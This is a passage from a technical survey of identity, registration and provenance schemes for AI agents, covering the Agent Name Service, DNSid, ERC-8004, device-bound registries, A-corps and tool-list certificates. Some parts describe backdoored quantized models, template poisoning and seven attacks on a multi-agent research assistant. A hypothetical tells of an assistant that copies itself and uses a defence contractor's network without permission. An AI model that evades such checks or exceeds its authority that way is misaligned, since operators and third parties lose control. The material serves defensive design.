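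The payment agent also needs something to compare the answer with, such as the supplier's legal name or LEI in the purchase contract. If it takes the name from the invoice, the attacker can supply a name that matches the attacker's own certificate. A fraudster can also set up a real company with a similar name and have it validated, although that costs more and leaves records.

A simpler defence works for suppliers the company already knows. If the contract includes the supplier's domain, the payment agent can refuse to pay an agent at any other domain, so the basic registration is enough. Legal identity matters most the first time two companies deal with each other. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that agents rarely have organisation-validated certificates today, so a payment agent that required one would turn away most honest suppliers too.

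### The supplier that changes its model

In the second example, a genuine supplier passes a security audit and later replaces its agent's model without telling anyone. The certificate remains valid and the agent still answers at the same address, but the audit did not cover the new model.

ANS requires the supplier to register a new version whenever its software changes. If the supplier complies, peers can see the new version number and ask for a fresh audit. But the audit report in the draft's example has an issue date and an expiry date but no version number, so a supplier could reuse the report it obtained for version 1.5.0 when it registers 1.6.0.

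If the supplier doesn't comply, nothing in ANS detects the change, even if the server now runs a cheaper model or an entirely different program. The identity certificate still matches its private key, and the log still contains the entry for the audited version. The monitor compares DNS records and published files, which the supplier hasn't changed, so it finds no mismatch.

None of the optional checks closes this gap. An LEI identifies the company that made the change, and an audit report describes the agent as it was on the day of the audit. Closing the gap would require attestation, which Courtney and colleagues list as future work. The identity certificate binds a verified domain to a version number that the operator chose, and the RA has never compared that number with any code. Courtney and colleagues therefore overstate what the certificate does when they write, in their discussion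 of impersonation, that it "binds a specific code version to a verified domain".

The log is still useful as evidence. If a customer later discovers that the supplier switched models in March, the log will show that the supplier declared no new version that month. That could support a claim for breach of contract. The prospect of such a claim might deter an established company, but it would hardly deter one that expects to disappear.

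### Unregistered agents, Sybil identities and rogue members

A mesh can use ANS to keep out unregistered agents by accepting only callers with a valid identity certificate. The mesh has to impose that rule itself, because ANS always lets the caller or receiver choose whether to verify. ANS also lets a group of partner organisations share a private RA and log and decide who may register, which suits a mesh well. The group could then require an LEI from every member and check it, even though the public version doesn't.

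Sybil identities are much harder for ANS to stop. The hotel owner who wants two hundred review agents needs only one domain, because a domain's owner can create any number of subdomains at no extra cost and register an agent at each. All the agents would share one provider ID, so a careful peer could count them as one. The hotel owner could avoid this by buying two hundred domains and opening separate accounts. A scoring service can group agents that share an LEI, but someone who wants to pass as many parties won't supply one.

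An agent that cheats its customers also keeps its registration as long as its records stay in order. Courtney and colleagues provide for revocation when an agent retires or its domain changes hands, but they have no rule for cheating, and the monitor checks only records, not behaviour. A scoring service could lower the agent's rating, and each peer would then decide whether to stop dealing with it. Courtney and colleagues leave rules for arbitrating disputes, among other matters, for a future paper on governance.

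### Who controls the registry

One objection to ANS is that it concentrates power. Courtney and colleagues describe the RA and the log as "chokepoints", and whoever runs the RA can refuse an applicant or revoke an agent. They reply that any organisation can run an RA, a log or a directory, and that several of each can coexist. Registered agents can also keep communicating while the RA is offline. But a working federation of RAs and the body that would govern it are still future work.

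A more technical objection is that the RA and the log's operator could collude. In ANS, each checks the other's signatures, so that a break-in at one is detected at the other. Courtney and colleagues admit that this protection fails if the two collude, and they note that the same company may run both. To address this, they rely on the distributed ledger and on federation, under which one company's RA could use another company's log. The ledger prevents the colluders from altering past entries, but not from sealing a new false registration with an accurate timestamp. The domain's owner might discover such an entry, and an outside RA or log might refuse to take part, but the ledger would accept the new root like any other.

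GoDaddy had ANS running months before the Linux Foundation became involved, according to the technology site It's FOSS, and built it on its own DNS systems and a certificate service with more than 100 million active certificates. GoDaddy's *ANS Developer Documentation* lists calls for registering certificates, checking DNS records and revoking agents. A small business could easily buy its domain, DNS hosting and web certificate from GoDaddy and register its agent there too. The nominally separate sources behind the three levels of verification would then all depend on GoDaddy, and Gold would add much less independence than its definition suggests.

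GoDaddy also has a commercial reason to want every agent to have a domain name. Sine (2026), its chief strategy and legal officer, argued for ANS in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*. CircleID notes that the rival proposal, DNSid, also comes from a domain company, Identity Digital. This commercial interest doesn't make the design wrong. Most businesses that would run an agent already own a domain, and a subdomain costs them nothing. Anyone can use the reference code under a permissive licence. The domain industry would profit most if operators bought a separate domain for each agent, which ANS allows but does not require.

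### Mock cryptography and working code

CircleID also reports that in June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reviewed ANS and found that its reference implementation used mock cryptography for demonstration. If the code now in use did the same, the signatures in the certificates and the log would prove nothing.

The finding most likely concerns an older program. Slides by Huang, published by the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, link to a prototype in Huang's GitHub account and describe it as a way to test the architecture. GoDaddy opened its separate repository in May 2026. By mid-June, its code computed real signatures, built a real Merkle tree and included a tool for checking receipts offline, so the description of mock cryptography does not fit it. The Linux Foundation project now uses the GoDaddy code as its main implementation.

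That code had a different weakness in June. In its default settings for local testing, the DNS check accepted any answer, and the CA signed its own certificate. More importantly, GoDaddy still listed a real connection to ACME's DNS test as a task for outside contributors. The published software could therefore sign and seal a registration correctly without confirming that the applicant controlled the domain. Such settings are normal in a developer's demonstration, and GoDaddy's commercial service may work differently. But anyone who sets up an RA from the public code should confirm that the domain test works before issuing a certificate, because the rest of ANS depends on it.

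The name ANS has been used loosely. Another paper titled *Agent Name Service (ANS)* presents a proof of concept for Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many machines. The prototype builds on the 2025 design and aims to let agents prove their capabilities without revealing secrets, and to let operators enforce policies on those agents. It uses decentralized identifiers, which a holder can control with a cryptographic key and without a central registry. Because version 2 is based on domain control instead, the prototype's results are weak evidence about version 2.

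### Since the move to the Linux Foundation

The Linux Foundation took over ANS on 10 November 2026, with a technical steering committee and 11 supporting organisations. CircleID lists Cisco, Cloudflare, DigiCert, Infoblox and Salesforce among them. DigiCert is a certificate authority, and Cloudflare and Infoblox provide DNS services, so these three could run parts of the system. That would make federation more realistic, though supporting the project does not commit them to operating an RA.

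The April draft was due to expire on 15 October. Its successor is a set of seven documents, ANS-0 to ANS-6, which cover identity, registration, versioned names, DNS records, the log, monitoring and authentication between agents. All seven were still at version 0.1.0 or 0.2.0, according to Le Fil IA's *Le standard ANS fait du nom de domaine l'identité des agents IA* (2026), an AI-written news summary. The project's website calls them "drafts under active development", which is more accurate than the Linux Foundation's description of the specification as "now formalized". On 16 November a GoDaddy employee proposed changing the documents' status to "Active", but the project had not adopted the change three days later.

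Early use is mostly in tools that help agents find each other. The Agent Directory Service of AGNTCY, another Linux Foundation project, can verify ANS identities. ANS Finder, a search tool, passes the conformance tests of a separate standard for discovering agents. The Linux Foundation presents both as signs of early adoption. They show that other software can read ANS records, but they don't show how many operators have registered agents or how often a peer checks the log before it sends money.

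## Registration by owners, ledgers, hardware or the state

The Agent Name Service registers any agent whose operator controls a domain. Four other proposals let different parties register agents. With DNSid, an agent's owner publishes the registration without needing approval. ERC-8004 lets anyone add an agent to a public ledger. The Agent Identity Registry ties an identity to a physical device, and the "A-corp" proposal would have agents act through legal entities that the state registers.

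Registration by owners, ledgers, hardware or the state has to deal with cases like a hotel owner who registers two hundred "independent" review agents. Each agent can hold a genuine key, so the main obstacle at registration is how hard or expensive it is to get another identity, which varies widely.

### DNSid: the owner signs

*DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)* (Ihsanullah, 2026) gives the example of an agent that signs a financial report and then terminates. Months later, an auditor needs to know who was responsible for it and which key was valid on the day of signing. By then, the agent's certificate may have expired and its domain may have a new owner.

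The owner of an agent named billing-agent.acme-corp.example registers it by publishing one text record in DNS, under the agent's name with the prefix _dnsid. The owner signs this record, which gives the owner's domain and points to the owner's public key, the agent's public key, a status page and the agent's entry in a log. A peer checks the signature, looks up the agent's status and asks the agent to prove that it holds its key. The peer also checks that both keys signed the log entry that created the identity. This stops an owner from claiming somebody else's agent and an agent from claiming an owner who never signed for it.

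The owner also chooses the log, which may be private. A private log protects business secrets, but outsiders can't search it for false entries, as they can with the Agent Name Service.

Ihsanullah explicitly leaves it to others to judge whether an owner is trustworthy, so the attacker with the look-alike supplier domain could publish a valid record. An owner can also put any number of agents under one domain, although Ihsanullah prefers one domain per agent. CircleID reports that Identity Digital, the domain company behind the proposal, spun it out in September as a business called Known. The draft expires on 31 December 2026.

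### ERC-8004: anyone can write

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. It has three registries, according to Monad, one of those blockchains. The identity registry gives each agent a unique token linked to its agent card, and nobody reviews applications. The reputation registry collects feedback from clients, and the validation registry records checks by third parties. Supporters want an agent's record to follow it across platforms, so that a stranger can look it up without relying on the agent's own claims.

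The identity registry has grown quickly since its launch on Ethereum in January 2026. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), a survey with later updates, counted 530,266 registrations on 16 chains by 1 September 2026. BNB Chain had 324,450 of them, Base had 80,641 and Ethereum had 50,657. The registrations came from 321,100 addresses, an average of about 1.7 per address, but the ratio was more than ten times as high on some chains as on others. An address is only a key pair, so neither count measures the number of operators.

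Some agents are registered more than once without any intent to deceive. In the forum post *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a developer describes running one agent on three chains. The agent has three identities and three reputation scores, and nothing on the ledgers shows that they belong to the same agent.

Many other entries are placeholders with no working agent behind them, according to *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a review of research on ERC-8004. Mafrur and Khusumanegara looked for evidence of real use among agents on Ethereum, such as declared services, feedback and transfers between wallets, and in *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (2026) they call early adoption "registration-heavy but operationally shallow". A contributor to the forum discussion *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* says that Ethereum's high fees discourage people from recording feedback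 there, and that agents may do much of their business off the ledger. This could explain why feedback is missing, but not why so many registrations are placeholders.

One party can also pose as many reviewers. RNWY, which runs its own registration service, quotes the ERC-8004 specification as saying that "Sybil attacks are possible, inflating the reputation of fake agents". The standard's designers let readers decide which reviewers to count. Independent checks would be harder to fake than reviews, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of ERC-8004 in use, found no live validation registry on the chains it covered.

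An ERC-8004 identity is also transferable, so an operator can build a good record and then sell the token, and the buyer's agent inherits the ratings. The Agent Name Service prevents this by revoking a registration when its domain changes owners.

### The Agent Identity Registry: one device, one identity

In *Agent Identity Registry System*, Drake (2026) models registration on the domain-name industry. A governance authority sets the rules and decides which hardware makers to accept. Registry operators keep the databases, and competing registrars enrol the agents.

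The highest level of trust requires a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most recent PCs. Each chip has a built-in key that nobody can copy out of it, and a certificate from its manufacturer. Enrolment works as follows:

1. The agent sends the registrar the chip's certificate and the public half of a new signing key made inside the chip.
2. The registrar checks the manufacturer's signature and computes a fingerprint of the chip's built-in key.
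3. It asks the registry operator whether that fingerprint already belongs to an identity, and stops if it does.
4. It encrypts a secret that only this chip can decrypt, and the agent sends back the answer.
5. The registrar creates the identity and issues a certificate for the signing key.

A chip can support only one identity within a namespace, the part of the system that one registry operator runs. The tie is permanent, so someone whose agent has a bad reputation can't retire it and enrol a new one in that namespace on the same machine.

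USB security keys, enclaves and virtual TPMs qualify for lower levels. Agents with only a software key get the lowest level, "declared". Drake suggests that registrars start with a limit of 20 such enrolments per hour from each internet address. Peers can see an agent's level and decide how to treat it.

Drake calls the registry "a birth certificate office, not a police department". It proves that an identity exists and is tied to a chip, and leaves reputation to outside services. The operator's contact address is optional, and an agent may have no human operator. A mesh that needs somebody to hold responsible would have to require more than this registry does.

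Very little of this exists yet. The shared namespace can't open without a governance authority. In an April version of the draft, Drake called this body the Agent Identity Authority, but the May version neither defines nor empowers one. Until the authority exists, any organisation with a domain can run a private namespace and act as its only registrar. Drake's own service, 1id.com, had enrolled a little over 20 test identities by May.

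### The A-corp: a company run by agents

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user who asks an assistant to speed up slow home internet. The assistant creates seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Together they end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and no company claims the one that approved the connection.

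Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose their names, and a national registry would store its public keys. An AI manager would hold the main key and could issue limited permissions, for example to spend up to $100. The law would treat anything signed with those keys as the A-corp's own act, however many agents took part.

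Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to make agents easier to govern. Agents need money and computing power to achieve their goals, and the A-corp would hold both. Its managers would therefore have good reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals, and courts could influence the managers by taking the A-corp's assets. No A-corps exist yet to test this prediction about how agents will behave.

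Arbel and colleagues would eventually make registration compulsory for agents that take significant actions in public, because they doubt that a voluntary scheme would be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to check its registration first, and a money launderer would rather not know who they are dealing with. The proposal would therefore also require businesses to check the credentials of any agent they deal with.

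In a footnote, they consider whether agents might create A-corps in huge numbers. They reply that each one would need a registration fee and some capital, and that AT&T has not set up millions of subsidiaries to talk to its customers. The AT&T comparison fits an honest company, which gains nothing from splitting itself up, but the hotel owner gains a great deal. Disclosure is the better defence, because two hundred A-corps with the same owner would look suspicious, unless the hotel owner paid other people to lend their names.

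### What 10,000 identities would cost

Suppose each identity must be tied to an item, such as a domain or a device, that costs *p* and can support *k* identities. Then *N* identities cost *N* × *p* ÷ *k*. The prices below are rough assumptions for illustration.

| What each identity needs | Assumed price | 200 review agents | 10,000 identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A software key | Nothing | $0 | $0 |
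| A subdomain of one shared domain | $10 a year for the domain | $10 | $10 |
| A ledger entry on a cheap chain | $0.10 | $20 | $1,000 |
| Its own domain | $10 a year | $2,000 | $100,000 |
| Its own USB security key | $30 | $6,000 | $300,000 |
| Its own legal entity | $100 fee and $500 capital | $20,000 in fees, $100,000 in capital | $1 million in fees, $5 million in capital |

The capital is not spent, but the owner could lose it in a lawsuit. It works as a deposit as well as a price.

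Even the higher prices may not deter the hotel owner. If the fake reviews bring in an extra $100 of profit a day, the owner recovers the cost of two hundred security keys in two months. A mesh should therefore set the cost of an identity according to what a member could gain from having many. Agents that vote or write reviews may need a registry that is much more expensive to join than one that is adequate for route planners.

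Higher ledger fees would help against fakes. If an entry cost $2 instead of 10 cents, 10,000 entries would cost $20,000. But honest clients would also pay more to leave feedback, and many wouldn't bother.

It also matters whether peers count agents or domains. Ten thousand DNSid agents under one domain cost only $10, but peers can count them all as one. They can do the same with the Agent Name Service. The hotel owner then has to pay for separate domains to have the agents counted separately.

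Drake's limit on software-only agents mostly delays an attacker. At 20 enrolments an hour, enrolling 10,000 agents from one internet address takes 500 hours, or about three weeks. Someone using 500 addresses could finish in an hour.

The device rule has an advantage over the other schemes because many honest users already own a suitable chip, so their first identity costs nothing extra. An attacker who wants 10,000 identities still needs 9,999 more chips.

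### Rented chips and private registrars

That advantage shrinks if the attacker can rent devices. If a physical machine with its own TPM cost 50 cents a day to rent, ten thousand of them would cost $5,000 for a day, while buying the same number of security keys would cost $300,000. A day is long enough to flood a site with reviews or swing a vote. Each identity stops working soon after the rental ends, because Drake recommends that login tokens last no more than five minutes and renewing one requires the chip.

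Pooling can last longer. An attacker could pay 10,000 people $2 each to install a program that lets their laptops' chips answer challenges on request. The agents could run in a data centre and forward every challenge to the right laptop. A criminal who already controls 10,000 hacked computers wouldn't have to pay anyone. Drake acknowledges that malicious software on a machine can use its chip in this way and leaves the problem to other security measures. A valid answer proves that the chip took part, but not that the agent runs on the same machine. Proving that would require measuring the running code.

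Virtual TPMs are weaker still, because whoever controls the underlying server can create as many as they like. Drake therefore puts them at a separate level.

The most serious weakness is in the private namespaces. A device can have one identity in each, so an attacker who enrols in 20 namespaces needs only 500 devices for 10,000 identities, or $15,000 worth of security keys. Peers normally don't see the chips' fingerprints, so they can't tell that two identities share a device. An attacker could also buy a $10 domain, become a registrar and issue 10,000 identities without any devices. Drake mentions dishonest registrars and relies mainly on a governance authority and registry operators to carry out audits and compare fingerprints between namespaces. Until those bodies exist, the device rule is only as reliable as the registrars a mesh accepts.

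### The other four kinds of unwanted agent

| | DNSid | ERC-8004 | Agent Identity Registry | A-corp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregistered agent | Peers can refuse it | Peers can refuse it | Peers can refuse it | Businesses would have to check, by law |
| Impostor | Can't borrow a real owner's domain, but can use a similar one | Can register under any name | Can't copy a chip's key, but can choose a misleading name | Faces penalties for false credentials |
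| Altered agent | Goes unnoticed | Validators could notice, once that registry is live | Goes unnoticed | Goes unnoticed, but the A-corp remains liable |
| Rogue member | Its owner can revoke it | Clients can give it bad ratings | Keeps its identity, but may lose its reputation | Victims can sue the A-corp |

None of the four gives a mesh a quick way to expel a rogue member. With DNSid, the owner controls revocation and may be the one cheating. In Drake's system, nobody can revoke an identity, and a registrar that suspects fraud must wait for the governance authority before deactivating one. Lawsuits take years. A mesh that uses any of these registries therefore needs its own list of blocked agents.

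### What a registry reveals about people

Flanagan imagines agents that help people cope with a disability, manage an illness or look for new work without alerting a current client. A person's visit to a website reveals which pages they opened, but their agent's dealings with a service may also reveal what they want, how much they can pay and what they are trying to hide. If the agent uses the same identifier everywhere, services can combine their information about the person.

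Drake deliberately allows this kind of tracking, on the argument that people need pseudonyms to protect their dignity and free expression but machines don't, and that a permanent identifier makes misbehaving agents accountable. This argument works for a delivery robot but is much less convincing for a personal assistant, because a record of what the assistant does is largely a record of its user's life. Drake does limit what registrars can learn, by barring them from recording which services an agent uses and requiring them to delete their login records within 24 hours.

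Ihsanullah's draft offers "pseudonymity with pierceability". An agent can have its own meaningless domain name, and finding the person behind it may require a court order or the domain registrar's cooperation. The protection is strongest when each agent has a separate domain. At the assumed price of $10 per domain a year, a person could keep five parts of their life apart for $50 a year, while an attacker would pay $100,000 a year for 10,000 identities. A price per identity can therefore deter mass registration without taking pseudonyms away from ordinary users.

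ERC-8004 requires no legal name, but its feedback is public, so anyone who connects an address to a person can see which agents that person has rated.

Arbel and colleagues compare the A-corp to a credit card. A shop checks that the card is valid, but only the bank knows who the customer is, unless a court orders it to disclose the name. Their registry doesn't quite fit this comparison, because they also want ownership to be transparent, with changes entered in a public record as they are for land. A shop could presumably look up the owner there. For owners to have a cardholder's privacy, the state would have to keep their names confidential and release them only to investigators.

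### Who could be shut out

Supporters of registration want to solve a practical problem. *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies want their agents to deal directly with other companies' agents, but have no shared way to prove who owns an agent or answers for it. Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, joined DNSid's advisory council in July. Ihsanullah stresses that taking part is voluntary, both for owners and for the peers that check them. But if the large platforms all require a record, an owner without one will have few platforms left to use.

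The groups at risk differ by registry. People without a domain can use DNSid through a hosting platform, but the platform then becomes the accountable owner and can remove them. ERC-8004 charges a fee but has no gatekeeper. Compulsory A-corps would be hardest on hobbyists, who would need a legal entity before their agents could do anything significant. Arbel and colleagues suggest a lighter version that covers only high-risk fields such as finance, healthcare and driving. They also note that people who act for themselves would face no new checks.

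Drake admits software-only agents because many legitimate ones run in places without a security chip, such as cloud services. A bank that accepts only the top two levels would still reject them. Drake's permanent tie between chip and identity can also harm innocent people. Someone who buys a used laptop or rents a machine after another customer may find that its chip is already registered to a stranger's agent, and Drake would not let them enrol it again in the same namespace.

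Flanagan questions whether a service always needs to identify an agent, since it can check an agent's permissions without learning who granted them. Drake's design includes a similar option, in which an agent proves its level of trust but withholds its identifier. This protects privacy but undermines the device rule, because if two hundred reviewers each prove only that they have a chip, the hotel owner can use the same chip for all of them.

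A mesh could avoid this by giving each agent an identifier that stays the same inside the mesh and is different everywhere else. Members could then count agents and remember how each one behaved, but other networks couldn't use the identifier to track an agent. Drake's namespaces come close to this, since a device gets a new identifier in each, although a governance authority with all the fingerprints could still link a device's identifiers.

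## Checking an agent's origins: code, model, training and tools

The Agent Name Service and its four rivals tie an agent to a domain, an owner, a chip or a company. None of them requires anyone to check the agent's parts. An RA could do this by asking for each part's provenance, a record of who made it and how. The route vendor, for example, may have written its own program, downloaded a model from a public website and installed tools from several suppliers. Each supplier can sign a statement about its part, and the RA can check these statements before approving the agent.

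| Part | Evidence | Who signs | What a valid signature proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code and build | Record of how the program was built | The build service | This service built the program from this source | Whether the source and the build machine were clean |
| Model weights | Hashes of the weight files | The model's developer, or whoever converted the files | These are the files the signer released | Whether a converted copy matches the original, and how the model behaves |
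| Training data | Hash of the data set | The model's developer | The data set hasn't changed since signing | Whether the model learned from it, and whether it is harmless |
| System instructions | Hash of the text and settings | The operator | The text matches what the operator filed | Whether the agent uses that text |
| Tools | List of tools, versions and permissions | Each tool's publisher, and the CA for the whole list | The CA approved the agent with these tools | What the agent will do with them |
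| Safety tests | Report on a specific version | The tester | The tester stands behind these results | Whether the tests covered the right risks |

### Source code and signed builds

A build turns source code into the program that runs. An attacker who tampers with the build can add malicious code without changing the source, so some build services sign a record of each build. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), the record lists the builder, its instructions and parameters, and hashes of the other packages that went into the program.

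The Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) scheme grades these records. Build Level 1 requires only that a record exists. At Level 2, a hosted service builds the program and signs the record, so a fraudster who publishes a fake copy of a package can't produce a record that points to the genuine source. Level 3 isolates builds so that one can't tamper with another or reach the key that signs the records. Users at Level 2 have to trust every developer who can influence the build, while at Level 3 they trust the platform (SLSA, 2026).

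The RA should decide in advance which source repository and which builder it expects for each agent. If it accepts any valid record, it will also accept one from a builder the vendor has never used.

A stronger check is to rebuild the program on a separate machine and compare the two files. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a free operating system, pass this test. The RA would need the vendor's source code to do the same, and many vendors would refuse to share it.

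### Model weights

A model's developer can hash the weight files and sign the list of hashes. The Open Source Security Foundation has published a format for this, and NVIDIA uses it to sign the models in its catalogue. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that operators still have to manually check the signatures on downloaded models.

Many operators also run a quantized copy of the model instead of the file the developer signed. The copy stores the weights with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. A third party usually makes the copy and can sign it, but Liu and Tsai point out that someone who had planted a backdoor in the copy could also give it a valid signature. To show that the copy is faithful, someone independent has to repeat the conversion and get an identical file.

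Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most-downloaded repositories of such files on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two had no suitable file, and none of the other 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion. The same conversion can produce different files on different machines because they do arithmetic slightly differently, and the file format has no field for the machine's settings. In a trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai worked out two missing settings and reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor, and five of eight on another. An RA could therefore reproduce many more of these files if it required converters to record their settings. Even an exact match doesn't protect against an original model that was malicious.

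Other agents send their requests to a model on another company's servers, so they have no weights of their own. In that case the RA has only the model's name, unless the hosting company signs something more specific.

### Training data, instructions and test results

A developer can sign a data set in the same way as a program. *Sentry* (2025) describes how to do this by hashing the contents and signing the hash. The signature reveals later changes to the data, but it does not prove that the developer trained the model on it. Training data can also pass safety screening and still produce a misaligned model, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in October 2026.

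System instructions are much shorter, so an RA could simply read them. They are also easy to leave out of a signature. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) tested 15 models and found that changes to prompt templates and settings files could alter what users saw without changing the model, so a signature on the weights alone would remain valid. The operator should therefore sign the instructions, templates and settings together with the model. An operator that wants to keep its instructions secret could file only a hash, but then the RA could detect a change without knowing whether the original text was acceptable. For example, the hash would still match if the route vendor's instructions had favoured a partner's toll roads from the start.

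For safety tests, the tester signs a report. The report needs to include the hashes of the model, instructions and tools it covers, or the operator can reuse it for a later version, as with the audit report in the Agent Name Service's example. The result applies only to the combination tested, because a model that passed without a payment tool may behave differently with one.

### What an agent can do and what it is told

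An agent's tools may change more often than its program or model. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets them call tools on MCP servers. An agent can discover and start using a new tool while it is working, and its certificate stays valid. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) calls this silent capability escalation.

Zhou proposes treating an agent's tool definitions differently from its users' messages. The model receives both as text, with no firm boundary between them, but the software around the model can handle them separately. Tool definitions determine which actions the agent can take, and they change rarely enough that a person or organisation can approve each change. Messages influence which of those actions the agent picks. Because messages change constantly, Zhou would record them for later checks but not require approval.

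The certificate therefore covers the first group. It contains the agent's ID and public key, the provider, name and version of its model, limits on its permissions, and a single hash of its tool list:

H = SHA-256(name, version, code hash and permissions of every tool, in a fixed order)

Zhou gives the example of an agent certified to generate code and run unit tests, which then acquires a web browser. With invented hashes, the check would work like this:

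1. The operator submits a list of two tools, code_gen and unit_test, and the RA approves it.
2. The CA hashes the list and gets a value that starts with 7b1e. It puts this value in the agent's certificate and signs the certificate.
3. The agent installs web_browser from a plugin marketplace. Its name, key and certificate stay the same.
4. The agent asks another service for access. The service hashes the current list, which now has three tools, and gets a value that starts with d40c.
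5. The two values differ, so the service refuses access, although the certificate is still in date and its signature is valid.

The agent can't write the new value into its certificate, because that would invalidate the CA's signature. Its operator has to apply for a new certificate, and the RA can then ask why a coding agent needs to browse the web. The old certificate would also fail if the operator removed or updated a tool.

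Zhou estimates that under rules this strict, an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, needs about 520 certificate operations a year. Computers can handle that easily, but an RA that reviewed every update would need a lot of staff. Zhou suggests letting a certificate cover a range of versions, such as any release of a search tool from 2.0 up to the next major version. That saves work but lets the tool's publisher change its code without another review.

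A tool list can also reveal trade secrets, which matters on a mesh that connects competitors. An optional version of the scheme lets an agent prove that its certificate is valid and its tools are unchanged while hiding most of the details. Checking this proof takes 13.8 milliseconds, while checking the ordinary certificate takes about 0.1.

### Seven attacks on a research assistant

Zhou tested the scheme on a research assistant in which one coordinating agent directed four specialists, all using real Claude models. The full system also included a signed log of the agents' interactions and a replay test, which runs the declared model again on the recorded input and compares the outputs. It detected all seven attacks:

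| Attack | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| An agent gained a tool | The tool wasn't on the certified list |
| A tool's code changed under its old name | The hash of the list no longer matched |
| An agent used Claude Haiku 4.5 | Its certificate specified Claude Sonnet 4 |
| An agent received authority from an issuer that couldn't grant it | It had no valid chain of certificates |
| An agent passed on its authority too many times | It exceeded the limit in its certificate |
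| Someone altered the log | The chain of hashes broke |
| An agent replaced its model's output with the attacker's text | The replay produced completely different text |

The checks raised no false alarms across 630 tool calls in 90 runs without an attack. They added about 10 milliseconds to a run of roughly a minute.

Zhou reports that all seven attacks went undetected with no protection, with the access standard OAuth, and with OpenTelemetry, a standard for recording what software does. But OAuth was never meant to check tool lists, and two of these three alternatives had no log for anyone to alter. Zhou also chose attacks that break rules the system was built to enforce, so the result mainly shows that the checks work as designed.

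The replay test was the only one that caught the replaced output, but it has bigger problems. Zhou ran nine models repeatedly on the same prompts, with randomness set as low as possible, and measured how many characters matched. Two outputs from the same model matched by 54% on average, compared with 11% for outputs from different models. But Claude Haiku 4.5 reproduced 99% of its own text, while Kimi K2.5 reproduced only 17%. For prose, Zhou suggests accepting any match above 10%, which is lower than the average match between different models, so a substitute could often pass.

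An agent can pass many replay tests and still misbehave occasionally. If a substitute model visibly differs on a fraction *p* of requests, it passes *n* random tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Passing 50 tests therefore rules out, with 99% confidence, only models that visibly differ on more than about 9% of requests. Passing 200 lowers that threshold to about 2.3%. Ruling out a model that visibly differs on one request in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 46,000 tests.

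### Changes that the tool list misses

The service in the worked example also needs an accurate copy of the current tool list, because a compromised agent could submit the approved list of two tools and keep using the third. In one of Zhou's demonstrations, a proxy between the agent and its tools checks each call. That works as long as the agent can't reach a tool by another route. Otherwise, protected hardware would have to measure what the agent is running.

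For a tool whose source code is secret, the list contains only a hash of its public description, so the publisher can rewrite the tool without changing the hash if the description stays the same. Some tools are also so powerful that listing them reveals little. As Zhou acknowledges, an RA that knows an agent can execute code does not know what code it will execute.

The certificate doesn't cover the operator's written instructions either, so it would still pass after the route vendor told its agent to favour a partner's toll roads.

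A tool's supporting packages can change even when its version number is fixed. James Lagermann of Corelight, a network security company, found an MCP server that had run with 15 different sets of supporting packages in five weeks, although its configuration specified one exact release. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports that 23 of the server's 69 packages had changed, including the one that handles cryptography. The program that launched the server downloaded the packages again whenever it rebuilt the server's environment. A hash of the server's own source code would not have detected these changes. Corelight also reviewed 35 MCP servers and found a similar weakness in the recommended way of installing 23 of them.

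The code hash must therefore also cover the supporting packages. The tool's publisher is best placed to supply this hash. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a signed statement in which the publisher lists a tool's operations, the permissions it needs and an expiry date. In *InterSAGE* (2026), the tool's provider issues a credential to one agent, and no other agent can use a copy. An RA can't rely on marketplaces to vet tools. According to The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), the security company OX found no vetting across 15,465 indexed MCP servers.

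### OpenID Connect for Agents

A mesh could also put claims about an agent's origins into its login system. In OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons, a server checks who a user is and issues a token, a signed set of claims that other services can read. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes extra claims for agents. It is one person's proposal, though it builds on widely used standards.

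Each token must include the agent's type, its model, the organisation that provides or hosts it, and an ID for the running instance. The model's version, the agent's capabilities and any attestation evidence are recommended but not required. A supplier could therefore move to a new version of the same model without making any required claim false. If the supplier switched to a different model and didn't update its registration, the server would keep signing tokens that name the old model unless it could check.

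Zhou's certificate is no better than OIDC-A at proving which model an agent uses, since both contain only the provider, name and version. They differ mainly in how they cover tools. OIDC-A lists capabilities by name, without hashes, so the list stays the same if a tool's code changes but its name doesn't. If the coding agent gains a browser, its existing token still lists two capabilities, and OIDC-A doesn't require anyone to compare that list with the tools in use.

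Attestation evidence could close much of this gap, and Nagabhushanaradhya's OIDC-A proposal lets services refuse agents whose evidence is missing or fails the check. A mesh that adopts OIDC-A should require this evidence, because the claims that OIDC-A itself requires are little more than a signed description of the agent.

### Harmful agents with genuine provenance

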